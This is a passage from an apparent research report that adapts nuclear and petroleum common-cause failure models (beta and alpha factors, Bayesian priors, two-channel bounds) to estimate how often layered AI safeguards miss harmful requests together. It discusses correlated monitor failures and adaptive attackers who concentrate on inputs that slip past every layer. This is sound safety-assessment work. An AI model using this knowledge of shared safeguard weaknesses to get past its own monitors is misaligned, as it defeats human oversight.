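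The three safeguards have different miss rates, so the analyst has to decide what β is a share *of*. One choice is the strongest layer's miss rate. With β = 0.1, the shared part is then 10% of 0.02, or 0.002. Subtracting it from each miss rate leaves independent parts of 0.098, 0.048 and 0.018, and

joint miss rate ≈ 0.002 + 0.098 × 0.048 × 0.018 ≈ 0.0021.

The common-cause estimate is about twenty times the independent figure and a tenth of the worst-case bound. It equals the independent figure when β = 0 and the worst-case bound when β = 1.

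This is still a modelling choice that the original model does not dictate. Taking 10% of the filter's miss rate instead would make the shared part 0.01 and the joint miss rate about five times higher. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, point out the same problem for hardware. When components have unequal failure probabilities, the model's answer for the same common-cause failure depends on which probability the analyst uses.

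The shared part supplies about 96% of the 0.0021. When miss rates are low, the stack's joint miss rate in this model is therefore approximately β times the strongest layer's. An assessor who sets β at 10% claims that the filter and classifier would together catch about nine in ten of the cases the reviewer misses. Adding a fourth layer that misses half of all cases lowers the result only from 0.00208 to 0.00204, because in this model the shared cause defeats the new layer as well.

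Rausand warns that analysts usually hold the total failure rate fixed, so lowering β raises the independent failure rate. If a developer fixes a weakness that all three layers shared and the assessor halves β, the calculation implies that the reviewer now misses more cases independently of the other layers. The fix should also have lowered the reviewer's total miss rate, so the assessor has to change both that rate and β.

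### Three or more components

The beta-factor model assumes that either one component fails alone or the whole group fails, so it cannot represent a cause that defeats two components out of three. In practice, most common-cause failures are partial. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, count 405 common-cause events at US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2020, of which 69 were complete.

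The alpha-factor model counts failure events by size. For a group of three similar components, let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of recorded events in which exactly one, two or three of them failed. Each alpha factor is a share of the total:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃).

Suppose the records show 100 events, of which 90 were single failures, seven were double and three were triple. The alpha factors are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. To turn them into probabilities, the analyst also needs Q, the total failure probability of one component, and the average number of failures per event, αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ = 1.13. If the operator tests all three components together, then

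- a given component fails alone with probability α₁Q/αₜ
- a given pair fails through a shared cause with probability α₂Q/αₜ
- all three fail through a shared cause with probability 3α₃Q/αₜ.

With Q = 0.05, these come to about 0.040, 0.0031 and 0.0040. Including coincidences, such as two components failing from a shared cause while the third fails by itself, brings the probability of losing all three to about 0.0044. The 100 events contain 113 component failures, 23 of them from a shared cause, so the same records give a beta factor of 0.20. The beta-factor model then puts the probability of losing all three at about 0.010, more than twice as high, because it treats every shared failure of two components as a failure of all three.

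The multiple Greek letter model expresses the same information differently. It keeps β as the chance that a component's failure is shared with at least one other, and adds γ (gamma), the chance that a shared failure extends to a third component. In the example, γ is 9/23, or 0.39, and βγQ gives the same 0.0040 for the shared failure of all three. Larger groups require additional Greek letters. Alpha factors are easier to estimate from event records because the analyst only has to count events of each size.

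### Failure records and checklists

Nuclear engineers have the best records. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and updates its alpha factors every five years, combining plant data with prior distributions. Ma and colleagues report that the factors vary greatly by type of equipment. Before analysts add data for a specific component, the average factors for strainers are two to three times the general ones, while those for pumps are 40% to 70% lower. The corresponding factors for environmental causes are also two to three times the general ones.

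Even this database gained only 13 common-cause events in 2017–2020, down from 164 in 1997–2001. Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make as failures become rarer, and think that a new method may be necessary.

An engineer without such records can use a checklist. Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes one with 37 questions in eight groups, on topics such as physical separation, diversity, training and environmental testing. The engineer answers, for example, whether the signal cables of redundant channels follow separate routes and whether different people maintain each channel at different times. Each "yes" adds points, and a table converts the total into a beta factor. This factor is between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

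Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist as insensitive because a plant usually has to improve several answers before its beta factor changes. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, object that the standard gives no basis for the points, so nobody can add a question in a principled way. They propose 33 more questions and a ceiling on beta of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on whether the organisation's safety culture is strong, moderate or poor. Two plants with identical answers could then have beta factors that differ threefold. The ceilings come from judgment and experience.

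### SINTEF's field data

Working engineers often skip the checklist and use a customary figure. *Typical Common Cause?*, a practitioner's blog post, confirms that a rule of thumb of 2% to 5% matches common practice for safety instrumented systems, the automatic systems that shut down a plant or detect fire and gas. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, gives 1% to 5% for many plants with good engineering practice and warns that the value can be much higher without it.

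In a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, Hauge and colleagues checked such figures against experience. Together with the staff who ran the equipment, they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They looked for dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or real emergency, and worked out which shared a cause. In one case, 19 valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections. In another, 11 valves were of a type designed to open on failure, where the installation needed valves that close.

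| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Beta in the 2013 industry handbook | Beta suggested by Hauge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
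| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

All seven suggested values exceed 10%, which is double the top of the customary 2% to 5% range and the highest value the IEC checklist can give for this kind of equipment. Earlier figures had come mostly from expert judgment and the nuclear industry, and Hauge and colleagues concluded that past reliability predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook 2021* (2021) updated the handbook's beta factors.

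The new values are less certain than they look in a table. For level transmitters, the reviewers found 54 failures, 13 of which belonged to three common-cause events involving nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives 24%. This is probably too high for a redundant pair, because the transmitters that failed together didn't necessarily back each other up. Counting each event as only two failures gives 13%. A third method estimates the chance that when one transmitter in a group fails, another given member fails with it. This gives 18% if every group has nine members. The reviewers assumed this group size because the records did not show which transmitters worked together. Hauge and colleagues mostly relied on the third method and then adjusted the results by judgment, cutting the value for fire dampers, for example, from 37% to 20%.

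Individual sites can also differ greatly from the average. Estimates for shutdown valves ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. Using the 12% average for the second installation would have understated its shared failures by a factor of more than three, even though the equipment, industry and country were the same.

### Differences between valves and safeguards

Common-cause factor models suit groups of similar components, which NRC guidance describes as usually alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Developers of safeguard stacks often deliberately combine layers that work differently, so using one factor for the whole stack hides the most important differences between them.

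Yang's tests of gates on agent actions show that a single beta factor can fit poorly. With β = 0.1, the model predicts a joint miss rate of 1.9% for the two judges that each missed 10.5%, and 2.2% for the rule layer paired with one of them. The actual rates were 5.2% and 1.3%, so the model also ranks the pairs in the wrong order. Matching the result for the two judges takes a β of about 0.46, while the rule layer and the judge need no common-cause component. Yang also distinguishes β from the study's own measure, the number of equivalent independent layers, because β does not indicate how many layers a stack is worth.

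A failed valve stays failed until someone repairs it, and a routine test will reveal the fault, but an AI safeguard may miss one request and catch the next. A harmful answer that gets past every layer may also leave no record that anything went wrong, so an operator's incident log could omit the events needed to estimate β.

Safeguards may fail together without a sudden shock that disables them all. In the earlier hard-case example based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, a β of about 0.49 reproduces the joint miss rate of two safeguards, 0.025. For three safeguards, the same β predicts a joint miss rate of 0.024, but the correct rate in the example is 0.0125. So a β fitted to pairs is too pessimistic for larger stacks if the overlap comes from shared difficulty rather than a shared flaw.

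A plant's valves face a fairly stable set of demands, whereas attackers choose what to send to a safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to a second family of attacks, the guard model's miss rate rose about sixfold. An estimate of shared failures based on the old miss rate would have been out of date, even if β had stayed the same.

The common-cause factor may also change as models develop. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, but the programs still had substantial common failures. The paper also cites evidence that, across many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as capability rises. If that holds for safeguards built on language models, a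 factor measured on one generation will be too low for the next.

### Adapting the beta factor to software

Shorthill and colleagues tried to produce beta factors for software without failure records. Their example was a digital system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Its eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, read sensor signals and determine whether a shutdown is necessary.

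They started from a hardware checklist that scores eight qualities, such as separation, testing and safety culture, and could give a beta factor of at most 0.3. They widened the range to between 0.001 and 0.999 and gave the most weight to diversity (how much the copies of the software differ) and input similarity (how much of the same data they receive). Input similarity replaced physical separation because distance alone does not stop identical programs from making identical errors.

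The analyst grades each quality, adds up the points for those grades and divides by 100,000. The eight processors had no software diversity, which added 23,976 points, and partly shared inputs, which added 10,112. Including the other six qualities, the software beta factor for a failure of all eight processors was 0.429. The hardware beta factor, based on the same qualities, was only 0.045. The two processors within a division also share sensors, and their software had an additional beta factor of 0.568 for failures confined to that division. The two software factors sum to 0.997, so under this method almost every software failure has a shared cause.

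For identical programs this is plausible, since copies that receive the same input should fail together. But the method's designers chose the range and the weights to fit their expectation that shared failures would dominate, and they note that the results match it. The numbers were not tested against operating data. The designers also limit the method to similar components and leave dissimilar ones to future work. Ma and colleagues report that Idaho National Laboratory began studying in fiscal year 2024 whether the nuclear industry's operating experience can supply common-cause factors for digital systems, and that the study was still under way in July 2026.

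The two heavily weighted qualities have counterparts in a safeguard stack. An assessor could grade whether two layers use the same underlying model and whether they see the same text, but the weights would be guesses. Changing the diversity grade from worst to best lowers β by 0.24, and the assessor would have to decide what grade two judge models from different companies deserve. Yang's results suggest a grade close to the worst, though few people would have guessed that from the company names.

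### Whether to borrow a factor

No published common-cause factor for AI safeguards appears to exist. Yang's joint miss rates are the closest equivalent, but they come from tests of one set of layers with no adaptive attacker. An assessor who wants a middle estimate but has no joint test results therefore has to borrow a factor from another field.

The case for doing so is that a rough allowance for shared failures is better than none. Any β above zero sets a floor on the estimated joint miss rate, however many layers a developer adds. It also expresses the assumption about dependence as one number that critics can challenge. Unlike the worst-case bound, it gives a stack some credit for catching what its strongest layer misses, which most stacks presumably do. A checklist can be useful even when its score isn't, because it makes engineers look for shared training data, suppliers and inputs.

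But the estimate depends almost entirely on where the assessor borrows the factor from. The table applies several possible factors to the three-layer stack.

| Source of the factor | β | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Customary range, low end | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Customary range, high end | 0.05 | 0.0011 |
| Highest IEC checklist value for sensors and valves | 0.10 | 0.0021 |
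| Hauge and colleagues, fire dampers | 0.20 | 0.0041 |
| Fitted to Yang's two judges | 0.46 | 0.0092 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0.02 |

The joint miss rate is about eighteen times higher with the value for the two judges than with the low end of the customary range. A developer who may choose the source will be tempted to pick a factor from the top half of the table, and a factor from an international standard looks more authoritative than it is, because the standard never covered AI safeguards. The petroleum industry's customary factors turned out to be too low for every kind of equipment that Hauge and colleagues examined, even though its engineers were borrowing from other hardware, a smaller stretch than applying hardware factors to AI safeguards. Errors in the opposite direction are also possible, and the NRC warns that uncertainties in its own models can overstate the potential for common-cause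 failure.

A measured factor would be more defensible. But a joint test good enough to measure β for a stack also measures the stack's joint miss rate, which makes the factor unnecessary for that stack. Beta factors are useful in hardware because data on thousands of installed valves can inform the design of the next pair. AI developers could build something similar by pooling joint test results for each kind of pairing, such as two judges or a judge and a rule layer. They would need separate values for different kinds of attack, and new values as models change.

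Until then, β is more useful for finding out what a decision depends on than as a default. In the earlier release example, the assessor should release the model only if the joint miss rate is below 0.005, a quarter of the reviewer's 0.02. The release therefore depends on whether the filter and classifier catch more than three-quarters of the cases that the reviewer misses. A developer can test that directly without running every case through every layer. If the reviewer missed 200 of 10,000 test cases, only those 200 need to go through the filter and classifier.

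## Bayesian priors over dependence

An assessor who uses a common-cause factor must pick one value for a quantity that nobody has measured. A Bayesian assessor instead assigns probabilities to the values the dependence might take and averages the joint miss rate over them. The probabilities assigned before any joint test are the prior. As test results come in, the assessor revises the prior into a posterior, so the credit for the stack can change with the evidence.

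### Mixing independence with the worst case

A simple model places the joint miss rate of the filter, classifier and reviewer somewhere between the independence figure and the worst-case bound:

joint miss rate = (1 − w) × 0.0001 + w × 0.02.

The weight w is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if their misses overlap as much as possible. For a pair of layers, w equals phi divided by its maximum possible value.

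Nobody knows w, so the assessor gives it a probability distribution. The joint miss rate is linear in w, so its expected value depends only on the mean of w. A mean of 0.1 gives an expected joint miss rate of 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.0021, and a mean of 0.01 gives about 0.0003.

Most of the estimate comes from the worst case even when the assessor thinks it unlikely. The worst-case term supplies 96% of the total at an average weight of 0.1, and still supplies two-thirds at 0.01. An assessor who is 99.5% sure that the layers fail independently, and puts the other 0.5% on complete overlap, should double the independence figure. An assessor's time is therefore better spent finding out how plausible strong coupling is than refining the independence figure of 0.0001.

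Before any tests, this model gives nearly the same result as a beta factor of 0.1, and like that method it cannot represent layers that fail together less often than independent layers would. A prior centred on 0.1 would have been a bad guess for Yang's two judges, whose weight would be about 0.44, and for the rule layer paired with a judge, whose weight would be slightly below zero.

### How many joint tests it takes

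Two assessors can agree on the average weight and still learn at very different speeds. Suppose one has an all-or-nothing prior, with a 90% chance of independence and a 10% chance of complete overlap. The other has a smooth prior, a beta distribution with density proportional to (1 − w)⁸, which makes low weights the most likely but allows every weight. Both priors have an average weight of 0.1. The table gives each assessor's expected joint miss rate after a run of harmful test cases in which at least one layer caught every case.

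| Tests without a joint miss | All-or-nothing prior | Smooth prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0018 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| 3,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The first assessor needs about 120 clean tests to bring the average weight down from 0.1 to 0.01, and the second needs about 4,600. A stack with complete overlap would have only a 9% chance of passing 120 tests without a joint miss, so the first assessor can soon dismiss that possibility. The second must also consider intermediate weights, and a stack with a weight of 0.05 would pass the same 120 tests 88% of the time. A clean run of 4,600 tests is not assured even with fully independent layers, which would have a 37% chance of at least one joint miss.

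The first assessor's speed is a defect, because the prior allows only two joint miss rates. If the true rate were 0.002, both would be wrong, and more testing would make the assessor increasingly certain of 0.0001, which is twenty times too low. Each joint miss would favour complete overlap by 200 to 1, but the 499 clean tests that accompany it on average would together favour independence by more than 20,000 to 1. A prior over dependence should therefore give some probability to every weight between independence and complete overlap.

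All of this applies to one population of cases. An adaptive adversary's inputs need a separate weight and joint tests of their own.

### The Reactor Safety Study's square root

Nuclear engineers argued fiercely in the 1970s about averaging over dependence. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the risk of accidents at US commercial nuclear plants, and its analysts had to estimate the probability of common-cause failures with very little data. They built one model that gave a low failure probability and another that gave a high one. They then assumed that the true probability followed a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) lying symmetrically between the two. The resulting estimate is the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product.

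One use of the method concerned three adjacent control rods, which shut down the reactor when they enter its core. Each rod failed with probability 10⁻⁴. In the low model, the rods failed independently, so all three failed with probability 10⁻¹². In the high model, all three failed in 1% of the cases where one did, which gave 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean of the two is 10⁻⁹. Even the high model's figure was a hundred times lower than the worst-case bound of 10⁻⁴.

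A seven-member group appointed by the NRC to review the study rejected this calculation. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They considered the low figure absurd and saw no reason to think that the two models were equally far from the truth, or that the distribution was lognormal. A normal distribution would have given the ordinary average, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the study's result and which they rounded to 10⁻⁶.

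Applied to the three-layer stack, the square-root method gives a joint miss rate of 0.0014, while the ordinary average of 0.0001 and 0.02 is 0.010. Like multiplying miss rates, the method also gives credit for redundant layers. Adding an exact copy of the classifier divides the estimate by about 4.5, and adding a second copy does so again. In the mixture model with an average weight of 0.1, adding both copies lowers the estimate only from 0.0021 to 0.0020.

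Using the geometric mean also understates expected harm, because it is the median of a lognormal distribution and expected harm depends on the mean. If 0.0001 and 0.02 are the distribution's 5th and 95th percentiles, its median is 0.0014 but its mean is 0.0052. With the release example's threshold of 0.005, using the median would lead to release, while using the mean would lead to delay.

Lewis and colleagues thought that operating experience offered a better estimate. NRC staff had found one case, in a US-designed reactor in Germany, where a test showed that the whole emergency shutdown system was inoperable. One failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of about 0.0015 per reactor-year. Assuming that monthly tests would leave such a fault in place for two weeks on average, they estimated that the system had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ of failing when needed, four to five times the study's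 own estimate.

They advised analysts to report bounds instead of a single number when data are scarce and the theoretical uncertainty is this large, and to carry the uncertainty through to the final result. They added that the bounds must be narrow enough to be useful, which ruled out the low model for the control rods. By that standard, the range for the three-layer stack is too wide to settle the release example.

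In their review, Lewis and colleagues considered subjective probabilities necessary. They pointed to horse racing, where the final odds are only the opinions of experienced bettors but match the results closely over time. They worried about cases where nobody has any experience, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. People who assess safeguard stacks are closer to the second situation, because they seldom find out how often the stacks they approved failed.

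### Other curves between the same bounds

Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, measured how much the choice of distribution mattered. They studied mistakes that a worker repeats, such as leaving two valves closed after maintenance. If the worker makes the mistake on one valve with probability p, the probability of making it on both lies between p², under independence, and p, under complete dependence. They set these two values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of each of four common distributions and compared the medians.

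| Distribution | Median when p = 0.1 | When p = 0.01 | When p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.055 | 0.0051 | 0.00050 |
| Gamma | 0.038 | 0.0020 | 0.00011 |
| Weibull | 0.044 | 0.0019 | 0.00009 |
| Lognormal | 0.032 | 0.0010 | 0.00003 |

At p = 0.1, the highest median is less than twice the lowest, but it is sixteen times the lowest at p = 0.001 and fifty times at p = 0.0001. As the individual components get better, the answer depends more on a curve that nobody can justify. Samanta and Mitra said this about the lognormal, and added that without data any other choice would be equally hard to defend.

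They took the midpoint between the highest and lowest medians and reported the spread between them as part of the uncertainty. For p = 0.01 this gives 0.0030, three times the geometric mean. As p gets smaller, the midpoint approaches a quarter of the upper bound, because the independence figure becomes negligible. Samanta and Mitra welcomed this, since they doubted that a very low lower bound should influence the result. The midpoint is still a convention, and a different list of curves would have produced a different value.

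### Priors from nuclear failure records

Analysts of US nuclear risk now have priors, drawn from failure records, for alpha factors, which are the shares of failure events that involve one, two or more components of a group. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021), from Idaho National Laboratory, describes how analysts built these priors. One version, from a 2010 paper, used 321 common-cause events from 1995 to 2005. The analysts adjusted partial failures in groups of one size to represent groups of other sizes, used a fitted curve to estimate how often a whole group failed, and converted the resulting shares into beta distributions.

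For a group of two components, that version assigns a beta distribution with parameters 0.4732 and 26.61 to the share of events in which both fail. Its mean is 0.4732/(0.4732 + 26.61), or 0.0175. The parameters add up to about 27, so the prior carries roughly as much weight as 27 recorded events. If an analyst then observes 100 events at a plant, five of them double failures, they add 5 to the first parameter and 95 to the second, and the mean rises to 0.043.

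The priors have changed considerably as analysts have used different years of data.

| Years of data | Both of two fail | All of three fail | All of four fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1995 | 0.0470 | 0.0258 | 0.0186 |
| 1985–2003 | 0.0309 | 0.0072 | 0.0037 |
| 1991–2005 | 0.0406 | 0.0087 | 0.0046 |
| 1991–2007 | 0.0257 | 0.0058 | 0.0030 |
| 1995–2005 | 0.0175 | 0.0059 | 0.0038 |

The highest mean for complete failure of a pair is 2.7 times the lowest, and for a group of four the ratio is more than six. These are averages for one well-regulated industry with a national database. The parameter updates published from 2007 onwards printed the priors based on data up to 2007, but the software behind several of those updates still used those based on data up to 2005.

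A single generic prior also hides differences between types of equipment. Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023), in *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, produced a separate prior for each type, and the NRC's handbook for risk analysts covers both generic and component-specific priors.

Assessors should not use these numbers for AI safeguards. For Yang's two judges, the 0.0175 prior implies a joint miss rate of about 1.4%, roughly a quarter of the measured rate. Updating on test data would soon correct the error, because the prior carries the weight of only 27 events. Of the 89 actions that at least one judge missed, both missed 29. Treating all 29 as shared failures raises the mean share from 0.0175 to 0.25. The method could still carry over to AI if developers pooled their joint tests, which beta factors would also require.

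### A second channel that may be perfect

For some designs, an assessor can avoid estimating the overlap between failures. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, considered a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is simple enough that it might contain no faults. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, which prompted their work, had a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a simple, hard-wired secondary system.

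Littlewood and Rushby did not try to estimate how often B fails. They worked with the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that at least one situation exists in which it would fail. Their argument has three steps:

- The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would always make it safe.
- If B is imperfect, the assessor assumes the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.
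- Imperfection is a fixed fact about B. If the assessor knows A's failure rate, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on the next occasion.

The probability of system failure is therefore at most A's failure probability times the probability that B is imperfect. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels would not be valid, because an assessor would also need the covariance of their difficulties, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. The covariance is unnecessary here because the second step already assumes the greatest possible overlap between failures.

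Dependence returns when the assessor is unsure of the two probabilities. If A fails unexpectedly in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements and so lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby handled this by setting aside a probability C that some shared mistake defeats both channels on every occasion. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

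With C = 10⁻⁵, a failure probability of 10⁻³ for A and a 10⁻² chance that B is imperfect, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels until each figure is 10⁻⁴ would cut the product of the two figures to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay near 10⁻⁵. C has the same role as the small weight on complete overlap in the mixture model. Littlewood and Rushby chose the value of C by judgment, guided by the limits that British assessors place on such claims.

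Few AI safeguards could qualify as channel B. A guard model that misses 3% of attacks is certainly imperfect, and so is any human reviewer. A better candidate is a short piece of code that refuses every payment without a valid digital signature, provided that the harm is an unsigned payment. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that nobody can bypass this check, and that a classifier in front of it misses 5% of harmful payment requests. The bound on the stack's failure probability is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, plus whatever the assessor adds for shared mistakes. This is an average over the assessor's beliefs. The stack probably never fails, but there is a 1% chance that it lets through up to 5% of harmful requests.

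An adversary could also invalidate the third step. Someone who finds a hole in the payment check (B) has a reason to concentrate on requests that get past the classifier (A), so B's imperfection would raise A's miss rate. To keep the bound valid, the assessor has to use A's miss rate against an attacker who already knows how to defeat B.

### The worst prior consistent with a few beliefs

Most assessors would struggle to specify a complete prior, let alone a joint one for two channels. Under conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the few beliefs they are willing to defend. The analyst then searches all priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the worst result. This approach resembles the Gamma-maximin rule.

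*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) applies this kind of reasoning to a system with a possibly perfect channel. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of its results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that channel A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that the probability of imperfection of channel B, the possibly perfect one, is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

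If the assessor has 5% doubt about one claim and 10% about the other, the probability that at least one is false is at most 15%, however the two beliefs are related. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that both claims hold. This is the lower Fréchet bound, applied to the assessor's doubts instead of the channels' failures.

The 85% figure doesn't limit how bad the other 15% could be. Both stated beliefs are compatible with a 5% chance that A always fails and B is imperfect. The expected failure probability could then be about 0.05, millions of times higher than 10⁻⁸. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one that fails so rarely that it is practically perfect. They too assume that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent.

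An assessor can apply the same idea directly to a joint miss rate. Suppose the assessor will commit only to two beliefs about the three-layer stack's rate, that it is 90% likely to be at most 0.001 and that it cannot exceed 0.02. The most pessimistic prior consistent with them puts 90% of the probability on exactly 0.001 and 10% on exactly 0.02, for an average of 0.0029. The Bayesian assessor in the release example used this prior, and so was already as pessimistic as the two beliefs allowed.

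The worst-case prior changes after 300 joint tests without a joint miss. A rate of 0.02 would almost certainly have produced a miss, so the remaining 10% of the probability now raises the average most if placed at a rate of around 0.0045, which could more easily have gone undetected. The conservative average is then 0.0011. No number of clean tests can bring it below 0.001, because the stated beliefs also permit a prior with all its probability at 0.001 or just above. To claim a lower average, the assessor has to defend a belief about lower rates. For example, if the assessor added a 50% chance that the rate is at most 0.0001, 10,000 clean tests would reduce the average to about 0.00012.

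If the assessor states no beliefs beyond the separate miss rates, the worst prior puts all its probability on 0.02. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives the worst-case bound.

### Whether the prior decides the answer

The main objection to these methods is that the choice of prior determines the result. This is largely true when joint tests are scarce. Lowering the average weight from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the three-layer stack's expected joint miss rate by a factor of seven.

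Bayesians can answer that the worst-case rule is itself an extreme prior. It corresponds to certainty that w is 1, just as multiplying the miss rates corresponds to certainty that w is 0. Bayesian updating cannot change a belief held with certainty, so joint tests could not change either position.

This answer works against anyone who offers 0.02 as an estimate, but it is weaker against someone who uses 0.02 as a limit on claims. A regulator and a developer who disagree about w can both accept that the joint miss rate is at most 0.02, provided the separate miss rates are right, but they have no prior they both accept. However, a regulator who uses the limit needs a separate rule for deciding when joint tests justify a lower figure, whereas updating a prior provides one automatically.

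How much the prior matters also depends on the acceptable rate. If that rate is 0.005, the assessor should release the model unless the average weight exceeds about 0.25. Priors with averages of 0.01 and 0.1 both lead to release, so the assessor doesn't need to choose between them. A prior based on Yang's two judges, with their weight of 0.44, would lead to delay. If the acceptable rate were 0.001, the critical weight would be about 0.045, and the prior averaging 0.1 would also lead to delay, while the one averaging 0.01 would still lead to release.

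Joint tests can settle such a disagreement. With the smooth prior that starts at 0.1, about 700 clean tests bring the expected joint miss rate below 0.001. A regulator could therefore publish a sceptical prior in advance, so that the developer could not choose it, and give credit only when the result is good enough under that prior. This would still take fewer than the 2,995 clean tests needed to show, with 95% confidence and no prior, that the rate is below 0.001. An expected rate below 0.001 is a weaker claim, since it leaves a substantial chance that the true rate is higher.

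Pooled results from joint tests could eventually give a prior over dependence a factual basis for ordinary harmful cases. So few joint tests exist for adaptive adversaries that a prior there would rest almost entirely on judgment, with little of the experience that Lewis and colleagues thought made expert judgment reliable.

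## Whether worst-case credit discourages added layers

An assessor who limits a stack's credit to the worst-case bound will often give a developer no extra credit for adding another safeguard. The developer may then leave it out, even if it would have stopped attacks that the other layers miss.

### What a new layer earns

Let m be the lowest miss rate in the existing stack and q the miss rate of a new layer. The worst-case bound is m before the addition and the smaller of m and q afterwards, so the new layer earns

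credit gained = m − min(m, q) = max(0, m − q).

Under worst-case dependence, a new layer adds credit only if its miss rate is lower than the strongest existing layer's, and then only by the difference between the two. Suppose the developer adds a probe with a miss rate of 0.03 to the filter, classifier and reviewer. The worst-case bound stays at 0.02, the reviewer's miss rate. Under independence, the joint miss rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.000003.

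The same arithmetic applies to removing layers. The developer could switch off the filter and the classifier and keep all the worst-case credit.

The probe's real benefit depends on how many of the existing stack's misses it catches:

reduction in joint miss rate = J × (1 − c),

where J is the existing stack's joint miss rate and c is the share of those joint misses that the probe also misses. Independence makes J 0.0001 and c 0.03, a reduction of 0.000097. If the first three layers really overlap completely, J is 0.02, and a probe that catches half of their joint misses removes 0.01, about a hundred times as much. A new layer is therefore most valuable when the old layers share a weakness that it lacks. Worst-case credit is zero even then, because it assumes that c is 1.

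Less extreme rules have nearly the same problem. With an average weight of 10% on the worst case, the probe lowers the expected joint miss rate from 0.00209 to 0.00200, a reduction of about 4%. A fixed common-cause share of 10% gives about the same reduction. In both models, no number of layers weaker than the reviewer can bring the expected joint miss rate below 0.002. The objection therefore applies to any fixed common-cause share.

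### What each rule rewards

The table shows how much each action would reduce the joint miss rate that an assessor credits to the original three-layer stack. The mixture column uses the smooth prior described earlier, with an average weight of 0.1. In the last column, the assessor starts at the worst case but accepts a lower figure if joint tests support it with 95% confidence.

| Developer's action | Independence | Mixture | Permanent worst case | Worst case until joint tests |
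|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the reviewer's miss rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Halve the filter's miss rate | 50% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Add an exact copy of the classifier | 95% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Add the probe | 97% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Run 1,000 joint tests without a joint miss | 0 | About 60% | 0 | 85% |

Crediting layers as if they fail independently encourages developers to add layers that contribute little, since a copy of the classifier earns almost as much credit as the probe and is probably cheaper. But a permanent worst-case limit gives credit only for improving the reviewer, even if better filtering would prevent more harm for the same money.

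None of the rules directly rewards a layer for using a different mechanism, because they all start from each layer's separate miss rate. A joint test can do so indirectly. Suppose the three-layer stack's true joint miss rate is 0.004, and the developer must run 598 harmful cases without a joint miss to claim a rate of 0.005. The stack then has a 9% chance of passing. If adding the probe catches three-quarters of the joint misses, the true rate falls to 0.001 and the chance of passing rises to 55%. Adding a copy of the classifier instead leaves the chance at 9%.

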